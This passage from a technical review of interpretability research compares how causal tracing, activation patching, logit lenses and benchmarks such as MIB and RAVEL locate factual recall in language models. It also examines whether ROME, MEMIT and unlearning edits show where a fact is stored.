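This is a demonstration of a tool, not a systematic experiment. Benz and colleagues mention similar patterns for other facts but give no numbers, and they say firm conclusions would need a deeper investigation. The results also tended to fall in the same broad region of the model, so they are a reason to distrust any single layer that tracing identifies, but not tracing altogether.

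The Eiffel Tower prompts suggest that the traced layer depends partly on the question, and not only on where the model adds facts about the subject. The wordings that gave layers 16 and 20 are identical up to and including "Tower". GPT-2 XL's vectors at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so in a clean run the vectors at "Tower" are the same in both prompts at every layer. If both peaks are at that token, the four-layer shift must come from the random noise or from how the model uses those vectors when it processes the rest of the sentence.

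### How the methods rank on benchmarks

Benchmarks compare methods by how well the components they select predict the result of an intervention. They don't measure whether the methods select the same components. *MIB* has one part for circuits and another for finding a particular concept inside a vector.

In the circuit part, each method ranks the connections between components. The benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes from the top-ranked connections and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1 on average, so 0 is the best score. The table shows the three settings in which exact patching was fast enough to run.

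| Method | Name copying, GPT-2 small | Name copying, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

*MIB* offers two explanations for why the estimate, surprisingly, beat the exact patching it approximates. The researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, and the effect of patching one connection may not predict the effect of patching many together. The table therefore ranks methods by how well they build circuits, not by how accurately they measure one component.

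*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that followed. The results suggest that the methods make partly different errors. One team averaged the scores of three attribution methods and a learned mask. The average came first or tied for first in all three settings on a measure that rewards components for helping produce the right answer. Another team found that some connections had positive scores on some samples of a task and negative scores on others. It left these connections out, and its circuits generally matched the full model closely.

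These results don't show which methods best locate the recall of a fact triple. The name-copying and arithmetic tasks don't require such recall, and the multiple-choice questions state the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). A fourth task uses school science questions, which require some knowledge but also reasoning and choosing an option.

The facts are in the part on concepts, which includes a dataset from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*. Its original version covers 3,552 cities as well as Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. A method has to find the part of an entity's vector that represents one attribute, such as Paris's continent. The researchers replace that part with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The answer to "Paris is in the continent of" should become "Asia", but the answer to "People in Paris speak" should remain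 "French". The score averages the two success rates:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}),$$

where Cause is how often the target attribute changes as intended and Iso is how often the other attributes stay the same. If a method changes the continent in 80% of cases and preserves the other attributes in 60%, it scores 70%.

| Method, on Llama 2 7B | New entities | New wordings |
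|---|---:|---:|
| Subspace trained to change one attribute and preserve the others | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| Subspace trained only to change the attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Mask over coordinates, trained to do both | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Mask over coordinates, trained only to change the attribute | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
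| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |

Supervised subspaces also did best on the *RAVEL* task in *MIB*. For a city's country in Gemma-2 2B, the average score over layers was 57% for a supervised subspace, 53% for a mask over ordinary coordinates, and 49% for both the whole vector and a mask over sparse autoencoder features.

The winning methods have an advantage because they are trained on the same kind of intervention that determines the score. Huang and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder features with a classifier that only predicts the attribute, so their comparison was rather unequal. *MIB* is fairer because it trains the same kind of mask over ordinary coordinates and over autoencoder features, and the features still did no better. But *MIB* uses "neurons" to mean the coordinates of any hidden vector, here the residual stream. Its result doesn't show whether MLP neurons, the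 units in Arora and colleagues' circuits, are better than autoencoder features for locating facts.

The methods' results agree on which attributes are hard to separate. It was hard to change a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude, with any of the five supervised methods, whereas language and continent were separable. The methods use the same data and intervene at the same site, so they aren't fully independent, but the overlap between country and language is probably a property of Llama 2 and not of one method.

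### Why patching looks early and lenses look late

Patching and lenses seem to locate recall at different layers. Hochman and colleagues found that LLaMA 3.1 8B finished the necessary processing of the subject by about layer 5 of 32 on average, while Gao's *MechLens* found that memorised answers typically became prominent only at the last layer.

Both results can occur for a single fact. For "Elon Musk was born in", Benz and colleagues report that causal tracing in GPT-2 XL points to layer 7. In a readout like the logit lens, "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. The results are more than 30 layers apart, but the methods measure different stages at different positions. Causal tracing concerns how the model processes the subject, while the lens shows when the answer outranks other words at the end of the prompt, after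 attention has carried information there.

The conflict mostly disappears when researchers patch both the subject and answer positions. In all four of the models they examined most closely, Park and Jo found an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the same sequence. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reads attention heads' outputs at the final token as words, so its readings also concern the late stage.

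Edits provide a further check because the researchers know which layer they changed. Benz and colleagues edited layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B to make Berlin the capital of Madagascar, and "Berlin" became the top-ranked word only from layer 23. So a long delay between the layer that supplies a fact and the layer where a lens shows it is normal. But the length of the delay doesn't reliably indicate which layer supplied the fact. After an edit at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL gave Musk a German birthplace, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24, 18 layers earlier than "South" (for South Africa) had before the edit.

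Results still differ in some cases even at the same position. At the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues' ablations pointed to earlier MLPs than causal tracing did. They used a different measure, a count of related words, which may explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does. In Qwen models, Choe and colleagues' results for early attention and MLPs depended on the test. Park and Jo found that early attention had a smaller effect than the MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B.

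It is also unclear how much the later processing of the subject matters. Huang and colleagues found that a city's country was easiest to separate from its other attributes at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, long after the point where Hochman and colleagues could freeze the subject in LLaMA 3.1 8B. The early vector may only identify the city, leaving layers at the end of the prompt to supply the country, or it may already contain the country in a form that is hard to isolate. A lens at the last token would show the answer appearing late in either case. Running the freezing test and the *RAVEL* test on the same model and cities would at least show whether the answer depends on the layers that separate the attributes.

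## Does editing a fact show where it was stored?

A successful edit may not show where a fact was stored, so editing may not settle disagreements between methods. If researchers rewrite one layer's weights and the model then names Rome as the capital of France, the old answer could still have been stored elsewhere. Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, ROME, to test their account of factual recall, and they used successful edits as evidence for it.

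### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. It changes one MLP's down-projection matrix $W$, which it treats as an associative memory, so an edit assigns a new value to one key. Moving France's capital to Rome takes three steps:

1. Choose the key. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "France", record the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and average them to get $k_*$.
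2. Solve for the value. Use gradient descent to find an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when inserted at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the predictions for "France is a" close to the original ones, so that France remains a country.
3. Update the matrix so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

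$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $C = KK^{\top}$ describes how the layer's keys vary together, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is an outer product of two vectors.

The two-fact memory used earlier shows the effect. France's key (1, 0) gave a score of 1 for Paris and 0.6 for Rome, and Italy's key (0.6, 0.8) gave 0.6 and 1. With $v_* = (0, 1)$, the edit is

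$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0.75\\ 0.4 & -0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

France's key now gives (0, 1), and Italy's still gives (0.6, 1). Italy's scores stay the same because multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the update perpendicular to Italy's key. A real layer has too many keys for the update to be perpendicular to all the others, so other outputs change a little.

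ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many at once. ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimises the squared error. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this change as what allows a single calculation to cover a whole batch.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). It first calculates what the subject's vector should be after the last of these layers. It then edits the layers in order, each time dividing the remaining change equally among the layers not yet edited. In GPT-J, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

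### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues score edits on CounterFact in three ways. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about nearby subjects for which the original object is still more probable. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL.

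| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Rewriting knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME is the only method here that does well on all three. The scoring is fairly lenient, though, because the new answer only has to rank above the old one and doesn't have to be the model's top prediction.

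### From a successful edit to a location

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they generalised best around layer 18, close to the region that causal tracing had identified. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. Their conclusion depends on three premises:

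1. The edit changes the fact, and not just the answer to one prompt.
2. Edits work better where the model stores the fact than they do elsewhere.
3. The edit replaces the stored fact and does not simply override it.

The paraphrase scores only partly support the first premise. Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits often fail to carry over to equivalent statements, including the same fact stated in reverse.

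Edits can also damage other facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another and found that the neighbourhood score kept falling with both ROME and MEMIT. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, and the model's internal vectors formed rings too. A ROME edit to one entity distorted the vectors of others, and the distortion was greater the farther the edit moved the entity around the ring.

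Even so, a single edit usually changes a model's recall of a fact in one direction across several wordings, so the other two premises are worth testing.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the second premise on individual facts. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored and edits work best there, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit at that layer than a fact with a weak one.

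They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. For every fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers, using the token where this worked best. They scored the edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

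$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}.$$

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. So once we know which layer was edited, knowing the tracing effect barely helps us predict whether the edit will work.

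This result calls for caution because ROME succeeded at almost every layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation explained by layer probably comes from failures at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, and with another dataset.

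They also changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. They tried erasing the right answer, strengthening it, making the model repeat the answer it gave when noise was added to the subject, and forcing the right answer despite that noise. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most when the edit used a noisy subject, but even then the layer predicted edit success much better.

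Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, as did Park and Jo when they correlated tracing with editing in diffusion models. Those averages can agree even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help in choosing where to edit it. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. They argue that it identifies where a run carries information about the fact, which is a different question from where an intervention can best change the answer.

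### Edits at random sites can work too

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how well the best possible edit would work at a site with no particular link to the behaviour. They studied whether Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, gives truthful answers to questions that often mislead people. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

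Adding a "truthful" direction to the outputs of the selected heads improved the answers, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But the direction was likely to suit the selected heads better than others, because it came from the same activations that the researchers had used to choose them.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit directly to favour true answers over false ones. In each layer, the edit changes the residual stream $r$ to

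$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_h W_h b_h,$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, and $a$ and $b$ are learned. Setting $b_h$ to zero for every other head confines the edit to the selected ones. With this stronger method, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training all the layers, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. The researchers then tried 24 heads individually. Five of them matched the fully trained model, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

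A successful edit at one head is therefore very weak evidence that the head has a special role. However, the edits were less local than they sound, because only $b$ is restricted to the selected heads, and the strength of the edit, $a \cdot o$, can still depend on every head in the layer. Truthfulness is also a general tendency, and shifting it from anywhere in the model may be easier than changing a single fact without affecting neighbouring facts. But the same concern applies to ROME because it also relies on optimisation, using gradient descent to find $v_*$.

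### An edit can override a fact

The third premise has a more basic problem, which follows from ROME's formula. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$ whatever the original matrix contained, even if the layer had stored nothing about France. The edit works only if $v_*$ at "France" can make the model answer "Rome", and step 2 already establishes this by gradient descent, before any weights change. Like a successful activation patch, a successful ROME edit therefore shows that the layer's output can control the answer.

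This weakens the case for inferring a fact's location from a successful edit, but it also gives defenders of causal tracing a reply to Hase and colleagues. An edit can work by changing any step between the subject and the answer. A model could therefore store the fact in the layers that tracing identifies and still respond to an edit made before or after them. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit at one layer may override what five or ten other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at one of those layers would work whether or not the fact was originally there.

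Another reply is that these experiments measure how easily researchers can insert a new answer, and a fact's location may matter more for removing the old one. Hase and colleagues also tested erasure and found tracing no more useful for that. But they counted a fact as erased when the right answer became less probable. A model can suppress "Paris" at the output while its weights still link Paris to France, so a better test is to try to recover the fact after the edit.

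### Does localisation help a model forget?

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to make the models give the wrong sport for athletes. They kept the number of trainable weights the same for most of the methods they compared. They chose one set of parts by causal tracing. Another set was the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport rose quickly, which they call fact-lookup layers.

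The researchers edited the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, then asked the models about those sports in multiple-choice form. Models with edits to the fact-lookup layers chose the new sport much more often, with accuracy more than 40% higher than any other method's. The researchers then retrained the models on the original sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining restored as much as 63% of the lost accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers.

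Probes gave a similar result. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Guo and colleagues conclude that such edits mostly change how the model extracts the answer and leave the earlier information in place.

Localisation can help, depending on the method. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, which often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. The probe result is partly circular because probes also chose the fact-lookup layers, but the multiple-choice and retraining tests avoid this problem. The advantage also varied with the task. On CounterFact, edits to the layers chosen by a similar analysis carried over better to multiple choice, but the retraining test didn't distinguish the methods because none of the models relearned the facts. When the researchers changed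 the sport of every player in one sport, most methods did about equally well.

These results still don't show that the fact-lookup layers store the sports. The sport becomes readable in these layers, so changing them could stop the information from reaching later layers even if some of it came from elsewhere. Checking where a model stores a fact requires already knowing the right answer.

### Facts planted in known weights

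In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created that ground truth by controlling which weights training could change. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let text about each group change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could change any weight.

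They then used existing methods to make the models forget the people in three groups, and checked whether each method had changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set shows more sign of the edit than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, the best of three methods. A comparison method given the correct weights in advance scored 0.915.

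SimNPO removed the addresses nearly as well as the comparison method, judging only by the model's answers. This is the clearest evidence against inferring a location from a successful edit, because the researchers knew where the addresses were stored and the edit mostly missed that location. The result also fits a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which Boglioni and colleagues summarise as finding that successful unlearning does not depend on changing the weights that localisation methods select.

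Editing the right weights did make some facts harder to recover. The researchers fine-tuned the edited models on other personal data, then prompted them 200 times for the details the edits were meant to remove. Models edited with the comparison method leaked the fewest email addresses, although SimNPO did equally well on numerical details such as phone numbers. The two methods also use different training objectives, so the choice of weights may not explain the whole difference.

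However, the planted facts are unusual, because ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to individual weights scattered at random through a model. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, scored near chance. Its low-rank updates typically change almost every entry of a matrix, so it could hardly have picked out such weights. It might do better on facts that a model stores as directions. SimNPO can adjust each weight separately, so the same limitation doesn't explain its poor result.

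### Using an edit to test a tracing method

Researchers can also insert a fact by editing the model and check whether a tracing method finds it. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT to change one fact at a time in layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B. They traced the same prompt before and after the edit with a cross-layer transcoder, then looked for features that appeared or disappeared.

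This comparison alone was far too permissive. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph counted as new. The researchers therefore discarded any change no larger than what they saw on neighbourhood prompts, which the edit should not affect, and 14.0% remained.

In a causal test of the selection, activating the top-ranked 5% of new features in the unedited model raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. For features tied to the old answer, ranking by influence worked about as well or better.

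After MEMIT edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, new features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, within the range of layers MEMIT had changed. Others appeared at the final position in late layers. The features that disappeared were mostly at the final position in layers 15 to 25, where the model had been producing "Paris". The method therefore found where MEMIT made the edit, but for the original fact it found mainly the readout. The comparison doesn't show where the model had stored the link to Paris.

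Planting a fact in a model tests whether a method detects a known change at a known location, and how much else it flags by mistake. This doesn't show that the model stores facts from pretraining in the same way, because the editor chose the layers and wrote the fact in a single calculation. The edit may also leave traces that ordinary facts lack. One of the new features in layer 7 ranked highly in 12 of 25 edits, most about unrelated facts. Friedman and Song suspect that it responds to MEMIT's intervention rather than to any particular fact. If so, a method could pass the test by detecting such traces.

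The transcoder also becomes less accurate after an edit, because it was trained to imitate the original model's MLPs and the edit changes what those MLPs compute for the edited subject. Whatever the transcoder's features can't reproduce goes into error nodes. Friedman and Song track this with a replacement score, which falls as more of the influence on the answer passes through error nodes. A single edit lowered the score by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed it on neighbourhood prompts.

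More edits make the mismatch worse, because they all change the same layers and each layer's altered output becomes input to the next. On edited prompts, the score fell from 0.47 after one edit to 0.36 after ten, then stayed near 0.35 up to 1,000 edits. Over the same range, the number of active features per token rose almost sevenfold. Fine-tuning the transcoder after a single edit barely improved the score. Heavier retraining would change what its features mean, making the graphs before and after the edit hard to compare.

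Comparing neurons would avoid this problem. ROME and MEMIT change only the down-projection, so every neuron keeps its incoming weights, and researchers can read its new outgoing vector directly from the edited model. Neuron circuits before and after an edit would therefore have the same units and no reconstruction error, even after thousands of edits.
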